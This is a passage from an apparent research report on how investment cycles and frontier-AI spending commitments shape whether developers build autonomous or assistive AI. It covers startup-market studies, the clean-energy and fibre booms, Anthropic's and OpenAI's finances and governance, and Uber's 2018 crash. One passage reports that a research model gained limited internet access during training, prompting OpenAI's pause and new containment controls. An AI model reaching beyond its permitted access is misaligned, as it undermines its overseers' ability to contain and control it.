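Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tracked 12,285 American startups that raised their first money between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They divided the 80 quarters into 40 busy ("hot") ones, when investors funded an average of 213 new startups per quarter, and 40 quiet ("cold") ones, when they funded an average of 95.

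| | Startups from hot markets | Startups from cold markets |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outright | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value of those that listed | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years, if listed | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent, if listed | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Careless investors in hot markets could explain the higher failure rate but not the larger successes, because they would also end up with weaker successes. Inventors also cited the companies' patents more often, which suggests that the companies were doing more original work.

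The gap in value is overstated because many startups funded in hot markets also listed when share prices were high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared startups that listed in the same year, and allowed for differences such as industry and revenue. Among startups that listed, those funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) were worth $54 million more than those funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th), about a sixth of the average value of $311 million. But startups funded in the busier quarter also had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% in the quieter one, so the bigger successes may not have paid for the extra failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced venture capitalists made money from these riskier investments.

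Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's own deals over time and found that the same investors chose riskier startups in hot markets. The inexperienced investors who enter during booms may therefore not fully explain the extra failures. Experienced investors accounted for most of the larger successes.

It is harder to tell whether the money changed investors' choices or exciting new technology attracted the money. To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so venture funds tend to raise more at the same time. Startups first funded after these inflows showed the same pattern even more strongly. The method would fail if whatever increased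 buyout fundraising, such as low interest rates, also made founders more adventurous two years later.

Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan, where he teaches, that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", along with more radical projects. If he is right, a boom also funds long-shot attempts at full autonomy without taking money from assistive products. His account fits the history of driver assistance but leaves out the competition for engineers.

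### When the next round doesn't come

Startups raise money in stages, so a sound company can fail if investors are nervous when its cash runs out. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, call this financing risk. They quote an email from October 2008 in which Douglas Leone, a partner at Sequoia, warned a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble. They use a model to explain why this risk is greatest for the most novel companies.

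Suppose a driverless-car startup needs $10 million to find out whether its technology works, and the chance that it does is 20%. If it works, another $10 million would finish the product, and the company would sell for $90 million. A startup with a driver-assistance kit needs the same two payments, but has an 80% chance of success and would sell for $30 million. If investors can see the first result before making the second payment, each startup is worth an average of $6 million more than it costs.

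If investors fear that nobody will offer a second round, they could protect either company by handing over the full $20 million at the start, but a company that already has the money will probably spend it even if the first result is bad. The kit would still be worth $4 million more than it cost. The driverless car would lose $2 million on average, so investors would drop it even though the technology hasn't changed.

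The fear can also be self-fulfilling, because each investor holds back when they expect others to. A startup with a rich owner doesn't have this problem, which helps explain why Waymo kept going through 2022.

Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, tested whether the fear of being unable to raise money is enough to change what startups do. Chen trained a language model to estimate, from 4.1 million news articles, how likely a startup was to have trouble raising its next round, then looked at startups that had raised money within the past six quarters and so should still have had cash. When the estimated chance of trouble rose by ten percentage points, these startups filed 8% fewer patents and hired about 20% more slowly. Their chance of failing in a given quarter rose by 0.55 percentage points, from a base of roughly 0.2%. They cut back most on exploratory and breakthrough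 inventions.

Weak startups may attract gloomy coverage, so Chen used only the changes in fear that followed wider shocks, such as swings in oil prices and exchange rates. Those shocks could also have hurt startups directly, for example by reducing their customers' spending, so the true effect of fear may be smaller than Chen estimated.

*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reviews research showing that in downturns venture capitalists favor startups that will break even sooner, or save their money for companies they have already invested in. After the dot-com crash, venture firms with heavy losses in information technology were more likely to stop funding their biotech companies, even though those companies had not caused the losses.

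A shortage of money doesn't always do much damage to a whole economy. *Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014) reports that companies that lost their local banks in the Great Depression moved from radical inventions to small improvements, but only in capital-intensive industries in the worst-hit counties. By one estimate, the 1930s were still the most innovative decade of the twentieth century.

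### Clean energy, 2006 to 2011

John Doerr, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, said in 2007 that green technology could be a bigger opportunity than the internet. Oil prices were rising and governments were offering subsidies. According to Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley, Cleantech Don't Mix*, venture capitalists put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 clean-energy companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into more than 100 in 2008.

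Gaddy, Sivaram and O’Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, found that venture firms spent over $25 billion on clean energy between 2006 and 2011, counting all rounds, and lost more than half of it. They also estimated what investors in a company's first large round, the A-round, got back for each dollar:

| Type of company | Examples | Returned per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nest, Opower | About $3.50 |
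| Financing and installing proven technology | Solar farm developers | $0.25 |
| Other services | Efficiency consultants, waste processors | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | Solyndra, Nanosolar | $0.17 |
| Combining existing hardware in new ways | Better Place | $0.05 |

The new-materials companies lost the most money, over $600 million for A-round investors alone. Several were making thin, flexible solar panels from a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. Conventional silicon panels were cheaper because their makers already had large factories and well-tested methods. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build electric cars and a charging network, then went bankrupt.

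The estimates are rough. Gaddy and colleagues assumed that A-round investors owned 12% of each company when it was sold or listed. They also counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money or being sold, even if it was making a profit. The software result depends heavily on Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion. Clean-energy investments made in 2010 earned 45% a year with Nest and lost 23% a year without it.

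The choice of dates also affects the result. Tesla raised its A-round in 2004, just before the period begins, and Gaddy and colleagues estimate that those investors made about 26 times their money by the time it went public. Including Tesla would have raised the return on hardware companies from 5 cents to about 40 cents on the dollar, which is still a heavy loss but a smaller one than the table shows.

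Venture investment in clean energy fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013. From 2010, investors sharply cut first rounds and moved the remaining money into software and financing proven technology. Some companies changed direction in response. Bridgelux, which made LED lighting, sold the remaining hardware part of its LED business to concentrate on software-controlled lighting.

Gaddy and colleagues, like Lerner and Nanda, think slow development and expensive factories made these companies a poor fit for venture capital from the start, so they don't blame the departing investors for most of the failures. They add that the companies sold into markets with tiny profit margins and that big energy companies had little interest in buying them. Drug startups also need a lot of money, but a large pharmaceutical company will often buy one before its drug is approved, so its investors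 get out early. AI startups have plenty of buyers, as the deals for Cruise, Fin and Cursor show.

The clean-energy boom left some successful companies, such as Tesla and Nest, but the thin-film solar companies did not displace silicon panels. Gaddy and colleagues warn against concluding that every clean-energy startup should become a software company. Software alone can't replace the world's energy systems, so they want governments and more patient investors to fund the other technologies needed. Similarly, an AI product that venture capitalists abandon may be useless, or it may just need more than ten years to pay off.

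Nest and Opower are this boom's closest parallel to the choice between autonomy and augmentation. Nest's thermostat regulates a home's temperature on its own. Opower helped electricity companies show customers how their energy use compared with their neighbours', and left customers to decide what to switch off. Both were in the only group that made money, so investors seem to have cared much more about whether a company needed a factory than about whether its product kept a person in charge.

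### Fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s

Telephone and internet companies built far more capacity than anyone needed in a boom that began in 1997 and collapsed in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which made the market very hard to forecast. Steve Cox, the president of a telecoms trade association in North Carolina, told the Richmond Fed that industry officials claimed the internet was doubling every 90 days, which would mean about sixteenfold growth each year.

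Anyone who believed this would want to lay as much cable as possible, as early as possible. The industry was therefore rewarding scale long before it knew what people would use the capacity for. NYU Stern's magazine reported in 2002 that network builders had spent some $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre, and that the vast majority was dark, meaning that it carried no data. (The figure counts each strand separately, and one cable holds many strands.)

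Demand didn't come close to filling the network:

- Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, from 2001, put the idle share at 95%. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls had fallen from $12 million to $1.8 million in about two years.
- On undersea routes within Asia, companies were using equipment that could carry 1.1 terabits a second, out of a possible 30.6, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*.

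Phone companies reasonably objected that only lit fibre should count as supply. Digging a trench costs so much that it makes sense to lay spare strands while the ground is open, so having a lot of dark fibre isn't necessarily a mistake. But the fall in prices is hard to explain without a glut.

This boom relied far more on borrowing than the clean-energy boom did. Companies with large debts have little room to wait for demand to catch up, because they must repay lenders on schedule. Noam (2006) reports that the industry built up over $1 trillion in debt worldwide and that its shares lost $4 trillion in value. Companies then focused on survival, cutting capital spending by half, and their research withered. The industry stabilised only in 2004.

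The evidence that spare fibre from the telecoms bubble later carried the modern internet is weaker than the bubble's many defenders suggest. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2023) gives his impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because manufacturers developed better fibre, and he asks the list's members for solid figures. Companies did pull some of the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom. An article in Communications of the ACM also describes companies laying new fibre while miles of the old cable sat unconnected.

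If AI investment collapsed, its chips might become obsolete like the old fibre, while its buildings and power connections might stay useful like the conduits. Computing power would probably be cheap for a while, which would help the remaining developers of both assistive and autonomous AI products.

### How much do these booms have in common with AI?

Of the three booms, only the one in driverless cars made companies choose between a machine that does the job and one that helps a person do it. Fibre carries any kind of traffic, so its investors did not have to choose between autonomy and assistance. Clean-energy investors could have backed both Nest, whose thermostat adjusted itself, and Opower, which sent households reports to help them use less energy. The fibre and clean-energy booms can show how investors treat risk, cost and delay, but not whether they prefer autonomy.

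The hot markets that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied also differed from the AI boom. Investors in those years funded more startups, with an average first round of $5.9 million, while a handful of companies have taken much of the money in the AI boom. Janeway and colleagues describe a model by Bernstein and others in which this kind of concentration reduces experimentation. If a few late-stage investors put very large sums into very few companies, early investors have a reason to crowd into the most likely candidates for that money instead of trying different approaches. A boom like that might produce many similar agents and few original assistive tools.

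However, Gupta and colleagues found smaller and more numerous first investments, which suggests that the AI boom may be encouraging variety among new companies while discouraging it among the largest.

Some AI companies will fail for reasons that have little to do with investors. Janeway and colleagues cite research on 46 products, including penicillin, lasers and television, in which a rush of new companies ended in a shakeout. These industries developed well before a formal venture capital industry existed. One explanation is that nobody knows at first what customers want, so companies try many designs, and most drop out once customers settle on one. If customers come to prefer agents that work alone, sellers of assistive tools will struggle even if their investors are patient.

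### What if funding for AI tightens?

Investors would probably turn to companies that could cover their costs soon. In cars, this meant driver assistance. This shift would hurt humanoid robot makers and new driverless-car companies, which need factories or fleets before they have much revenue. Chen found that larger and later-stage startups react most to the fear of a funding shortage, so the bigger robot makers might cut their more ambitious projects before the money ran out.

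AI agents are different because many already have paying customers. If finished work sells for more than a tool does, an agent may break even sooner, and investors with less money could then favour the more autonomous product. A funding shortage could also make existing products more autonomous, because a startup that sells finished work could save cash quickly by checking less of it. A shortage might therefore reduce autonomy in vehicles but increase it in office work.

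Alphabet and Amazon could keep funding robotaxis from their other profits, but companies that depended on outside money would have to change course or sell themselves. The most ambitious kinds of autonomy could then end up with a few very large owners.

The prediction would be wrong if robot makers could raise money in a downturn as easily as companies with established software. If Alphabet and Amazon cut back at the same time as the startups, disappointment with the technology would explain the cutbacks better than a shortage of money.

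A sudden funding shortage would also split similar startups, almost by chance, into those that had raised a large round just before it and those that needed one just after. If both groups then built equally autonomous products, investors would influence the design of AI much less than their critics believe.

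## How does the cost of frontier AI affect what its developers build?

Alphabet can pay for Waymo out of its other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which train frontier AI (the most capable general models), have no older business to fund them. They have promised to buy computing power for years ahead and will have to sell a lot of AI to pay for it. If a machine that does a whole job earns more than a tool that helps a worker, these commitments could push both companies toward autonomy even if no investor asks for it.

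### How much revenue would Anthropic need?

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and spent $17.5 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

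The total depends on which contracts count. A week earlier, working from the first version of the prospectus, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put a "$441 billion asterisk" on the company's results, while Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, added up individual deals and got nearly $800 billion. Some contracts are much easier to cancel than others. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

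Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing power bought under long contracts. That gives it a good reason to sign them, but it then owes the money even if customers lose interest.

The table below estimates how much revenue the commitments require. It spreads the $895.4 billion evenly over five, seven or ten years, because the investment firm inter.capital reports that Anthropic's deal with Amazon runs for ten years and its deal with Google from 2027 to 2031. To account for Anthropic's remaining costs, such as staff, the table also assumes that the company needs to keep earning $2.08 for every dollar it spends on computing and infrastructure. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned this much in the second quarter, which left an operating profit of 8%.

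The last two columns compare the result with what businesses outside China spend on software each year (almost $1.5 trillion, according to an analyst Fried quotes) and with the economic value knowledge workers produce each year ($40 trillion, according to Anthropic's prospectus).

| Commitments spread over | Cost per year | Revenue needed per year | Share of business software spending | Share of the value of knowledge work |
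|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $179 billion | $372 billion | 25% | 0.9% |
| 7 years | $128 billion | $266 billion | 18% | 0.7% |
| 10 years | $90 billion | $186 billion | 12% | 0.5% |

Anthropic won't pay in equal instalments, and some of the money isn't for computing. The figures may still be too low, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to need more computing power than it has ordered.

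At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow between 2.7 and 5.5 times. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and five more quarters at that pace would take it past the highest figure in the table. But growth is slowing quickly, from 144% in the second quarter.

OpenAI has published much less. The Financial Times found that it spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect around $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. That is $120 billion a year over five years, which would take $250 billion of annual revenue to support at Anthropic's ratio.

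Adding this to the middle row of the table gives about $516 billion a year for the two companies. That is a third of what businesses outside China spend on software, and Google, Microsoft and thousands of ordinary software firms are competing for the same budgets. But it is only 1.3% of the value of knowledge work, and the world's total wages are larger still, at perhaps $60 trillion. The commitments therefore give both companies a strong reason to look beyond software budgets to the money employers spend on people.

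AI developers could earn some of that money without replacing anyone. Anthropic could reach the $266 billion in the middle row with 111 million professionals paying $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That is 3% of the median pay of an American aircraft mechanic, so a tool that made the mechanic even slightly more productive could be worth the price. But at $20 a month, Anthropic would need 1.1 billion paying customers.

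If Anthropic instead earned it all by replacing labour, and charged 10 cents for each dollar of labour it replaced, about the same ratio as Intercom's Fin to a human agent, it would have to take over $2.7 trillion of work a year. That is around a fifteenth of everything knowledge workers produce. Neither route looks obviously easier, so the size of the bill alone doesn't determine whether developers build for assistance or autonomy.

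### Why fixed costs favour agents

According to Fried, many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and make no multiyear commitment, while Anthropic must make minimum payments for computing however little it uses. Chips it has already paid for earn nothing when idle, so almost any extra use is worth selling.

Having a person check all of an AI's output limits how much it can be used. A lawyer who reads every clause Claude drafts can get through only so many in a day. An agent can work all night, checking its own drafts and redoing any that are wrong, and the customer pays for all of that use.

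Falling prices make this limit more of a problem. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. A commentary in Fortune (2026) estimates that openly available models are pushing down the price of running AI by 30% to 50% a year. If prices halved every year, customers would need to use sixteen times as much AI for Anthropic to quadruple its revenue in two years, and professionals are unlikely to read sixteen times as many answers.

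Anthropic cannot easily save money by halting work on new models. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers switch quickly to newer models, so a company that stopped training them could lose most of its sales within a year.

This is a better argument than the one about carried interest, because it applies even to an honest company with patient shareholders. But it only explains why developers would favour agents that use a lot of computing, and those agents can still be supervised. An agent could work for hours and still ask a person before sending an email or deleting a file. Customers who pay by use also have a reason to stop an agent that runs up a bill without doing anything useful.

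The need to fill data centres can't be the only reason developers build agents. Google sells coding agents too, although Alphabet's other profits could pay for its AI without them.

### What do the companies tell investors?

In August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors it could pursue a market worth more than $30 trillion a year. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) explains that Anthropic, like Bek, based its estimate on the work AI could do rather than on software spending. The 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. The prospectus put the potential market even higher than the Journal had reported, at $40 trillion.

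Companies preparing to go public have often claimed huge potential markets. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the value of every mile that people travel by car or public transport. WeWork claimed $3 trillion in an offering it later abandoned. Companies use these numbers mostly to justify a high share price, and they don't have to believe they will collect much of the money.

Anthropic counts work as its market, but that doesn't commit it to replacing workers, since it could also sell to the people who do the work. The commentary in Fortune describes the pitch behind the large AI listings as a story about "augmented knowledge workers", but argues that the data don't yet support it.

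Sellers of finished work already pass much of the savings from AI on to customers, and model makers have to share what is left. In 第一财经's *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), a Chinese business article on the $30 trillion figure, the employer might keep $20 of a saving, while a cloud company and a startup selling the agent get $5 each and the company that trained the model gets only part of the rest. The less that company keeps from each job, the more jobs its AI has to do to earn the same revenue.

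In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This goes well beyond selling autonomy to customers, because Anthropic's researchers would be handing more of their own work to AI. It also ties autonomy to the company's survival, so an investor who accepted the plan would have little reason to ask Anthropic to slow it down.

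OpenAI's pitch is harder to examine because its prospectus was still confidential in mid-September. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) mention in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that by July there were reports that OpenAI had put off the listing until 2027.

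In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors it planned to charge $2,000 a month for an agent aimed at highly paid knowledge workers, and up to $20,000 a month for one that could do PhD-level research. The top price is closer to a salary than to the price of a software subscription. Yet OpenAI expected agents to bring in only 20% to 25% of its revenue in the long run. According to the CNBC report of February 2026, OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, split almost equally between consumers and businesses.

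### What do they sell?

The products are less autonomous than the pitch to investors suggests. In about half of the conversations in Claude's chat service, people still work with the AI instead of handing it a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from $1 billion of annualised revenue in November 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to inter.capital. Anthropic's total had reached about $9 billion by the end of 2025, so the agent was then a small part of the business. Other companies also build agents on Claude and pay Anthropic to use its API, so the true share of autonomous use is larger and hard to measure.

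Anthropic has taken little of what its customers spend on payroll. Half of the Fortune 500 pay it at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that level, they could be using their ordinary technology budgets to buy assistants for their staff.

Lorica doubts that the success of coding agents will carry over to other work. When software becomes cheaper, companies may build more of it, so programmers and agents can both stay busy, but processing insurance claims faster doesn't produce more claims. If he is right, Anthropic has done best so far in a field where it can sell a lot of AI without replacing people, and its products may have to replace more workers as it expands into other fields. Cowork, its agent for office work, should show whether that happens.

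### What can investors make them do?

Anthropic's shareholders have remarkably little formal power. It is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. For Anthropic, that purpose is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what:

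- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Ordinary shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- A further class of shares, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, carries no votes.

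Public shareholders can't elect any directors without the founders or the trust, even if they all vote together. Amazon and Google could not use non-voting shares to demand a more autonomous Claude.

The trust may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it is more like an ordinary good-governance body than one concerned with AI safety. In an announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trust checks the founders as well as investors, and nobody has yet seen what happens when they disagree.

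Before Anthropic went public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to humanity. Any discount must have been small, because Anthropic priced its shares above its announced range, as Scripps News reported, and they rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors may have believed in the public purpose or decided that it wouldn't cost them much.

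Business partners have more leverage than shareholders. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These three companies are also its shareholders, suppliers and competitors. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A large customer that wanted more autonomous agents would probably get more attention than a pension fund that wanted fewer. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these partners has asked for a particular product.

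OpenAI's investors have had more say over its structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would keep the rest. The cap still allowed large profits, but it removed the reward for turning a hundredfold gain into a thousandfold one, which matters a great deal to large funds that get most of their returns from a few investments.

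Later investors pressed OpenAI to change this. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a more conventional company within two years, Reuters reported. In 2025, SoftBank said a planned $40 billion investment could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank had earlier made most of its money for Cruise depend on removing the driver. Its condition for OpenAI concerned the company's legal form, which affects how much investors can gain but does not directly affect what OpenAI builds.

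In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit kept 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27%. Investors have no formal power to choose the board, but they had just shown that they could change the company by threatening to withhold money.

One of OpenAI's funding terms gave Microsoft an incentive against highly autonomous AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so Microsoft stood to lose access if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had achieved it. The 2025 restructuring weakened this incentive by extending Microsoft's rights to 2032, including rights to models developed after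 such a declaration.

OpenAI published that definition before Microsoft first invested in 2019, so no large investor can have persuaded the company to pursue autonomy. Much of its income has also come from assistive products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2024 that consumer subscriptions brought in about three quarters of revenue, mostly from people who ask ChatGPT questions and read the answers. Investors seem to have funded an aim OpenAI already had, much as they did for Cruise.

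### Have the companies given up money for safety?

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice revenue, and decisions that cost it money are better evidence.

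In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was unusually good at hacking, but let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, and probably some later revenue from customers who disliked the safeguards.

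Anthropic made this sacrifice while its revenue was growing quickly, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the restriction was in force. The restriction limited who could use a dangerous ability, but the selected organisations could still let the model work on its own. The episode shows that commercial pressure didn't override a safety concern at a company with plenty of customers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would make a profitable agent less autonomous.

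OpenAI's pause bears more directly on autonomy. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Afterwards it cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI spent about $1 billion every eleven days in 2025, so even a short interruption can be expensive, though the pause would have idled only part of its computers.

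OpenAI resumed within two weeks, and the new controls apply to how it trains models, not to how autonomous its products are. Pausing to fix a containment failure also protects the business, since a model that escaped during training could do OpenAI far more harm than losing eleven days of work. It would be stronger evidence if a company permanently gave up an autonomous product while a rival kept selling one.

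Anthropic doesn't appear willing to go that far alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but insists that other measures to slow AI development apply to the whole industry. Anthropic can afford some delay for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which on the table's assumptions would cover its commitments for ten to twenty months with no revenue. A company with smaller reserves would find a long pause much harder to justify, and most of Anthropic's large payments to suppliers are still to come.

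## Did pressure from funders weaken safety in self-driving companies?

Unlike Anthropic, which has enough cash to delay a product for months, companies that built self-driving cars and trucks often had to show progress before their money, or their owner's patience, ran out. That pressure may have contributed to two serious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023. The founder of Starsky Robotics, a truck startup that closed in 2020, said that investors had little interest in safety. For all three companies, it is much easier to find out what they did than why.

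### Uber's crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

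| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
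| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to react, but the software did not tell the operator that it was pausing. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

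The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this driver-assistance feature might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, so it might have protected Herzberg better than the experimental system that replaced it.

The operator of Uber's self-driving test car was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked such recordings. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

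Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it moved to one. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events, and that having one person per car allowed it to run more test cars.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. None of the agency's 19 findings concerns investors or deadlines.

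### Was Uber in a hurry?

Most of the evidence of hurry comes from news reports. ABC15, describing internal documents obtained by The New York Times, reported that Uber wanted approval to start testing a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018 and was pushing its cars there to log more miles. Business Insider reported that the cars were having trouble meeting a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email in which a manager, Robbie Miller, warned Uber's leaders about frequent accidents.

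Uber was losing a great deal of money, and driverless cars would remove the cost of paying drivers. But developing them was so expensive that Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, considered closing the self-driving unit, according to GeekWire.

Seven current and former employees told Business Insider in 2018 that managers of Uber's self-driving unit feared the company's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project and wanted to impress him with a smooth ride, planned for around April. A November 2017 planning document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration. Two days later, engineers emailed colleagues that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

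The link between the two messages is an inference, although the timing looks damning. The engineers said their reason was safety, because a car that suddenly brakes or swerves can endanger the drivers around it. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. False alarms are both dangerous and unpleasant for passengers, so Uber's stated worry about them could have been about safety or comfort.

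Uber's move to one operator is better evidence, because the company said it wanted to run more test cars. Soon afterwards, its engineers made the car depend on that operator in emergencies. Within about two months, Uber had weakened two safeguards that could have compensated for each other.

Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had ended them. It admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider reported that Khosrowshahi and the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, played down the article when employees asked about it.

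Uber was already rushing to develop driverless cars before Khosrowshahi had doubts about the effort. In 2016, the self-driving unit's previous head, Anthony Levandowski, told engineers to prepare cars to run in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. The later threat to close the unit may have increased the rush.

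Some of Uber's outside investors wanted the company to spend less on autonomy rather than make faster progress. Reuters' *Uber advised to sell off its self-driving unit after incurring losses* (2018) reports that investors advised Uber to sell the unit, which had been losing $125 million to $200 million a quarter. The report appeared five months after the crash, so it doesn't show what investors wanted beforehand. Still, managers can feel a threat to cut funding as pressure for quick results.

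Herzberg's death did not stop other investors from backing Uber's self-driving unit. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund announced that they would invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion (Toyota, 2019). That was 13 months after her death and seven months before the NTSB finished its report. By then Uber had put a second person back in each car, stopped holding back emergency braking and left Volvo's system switched on, so the investors may have thought that it had fixed the problem.

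### Cruise's crash and its growth targets

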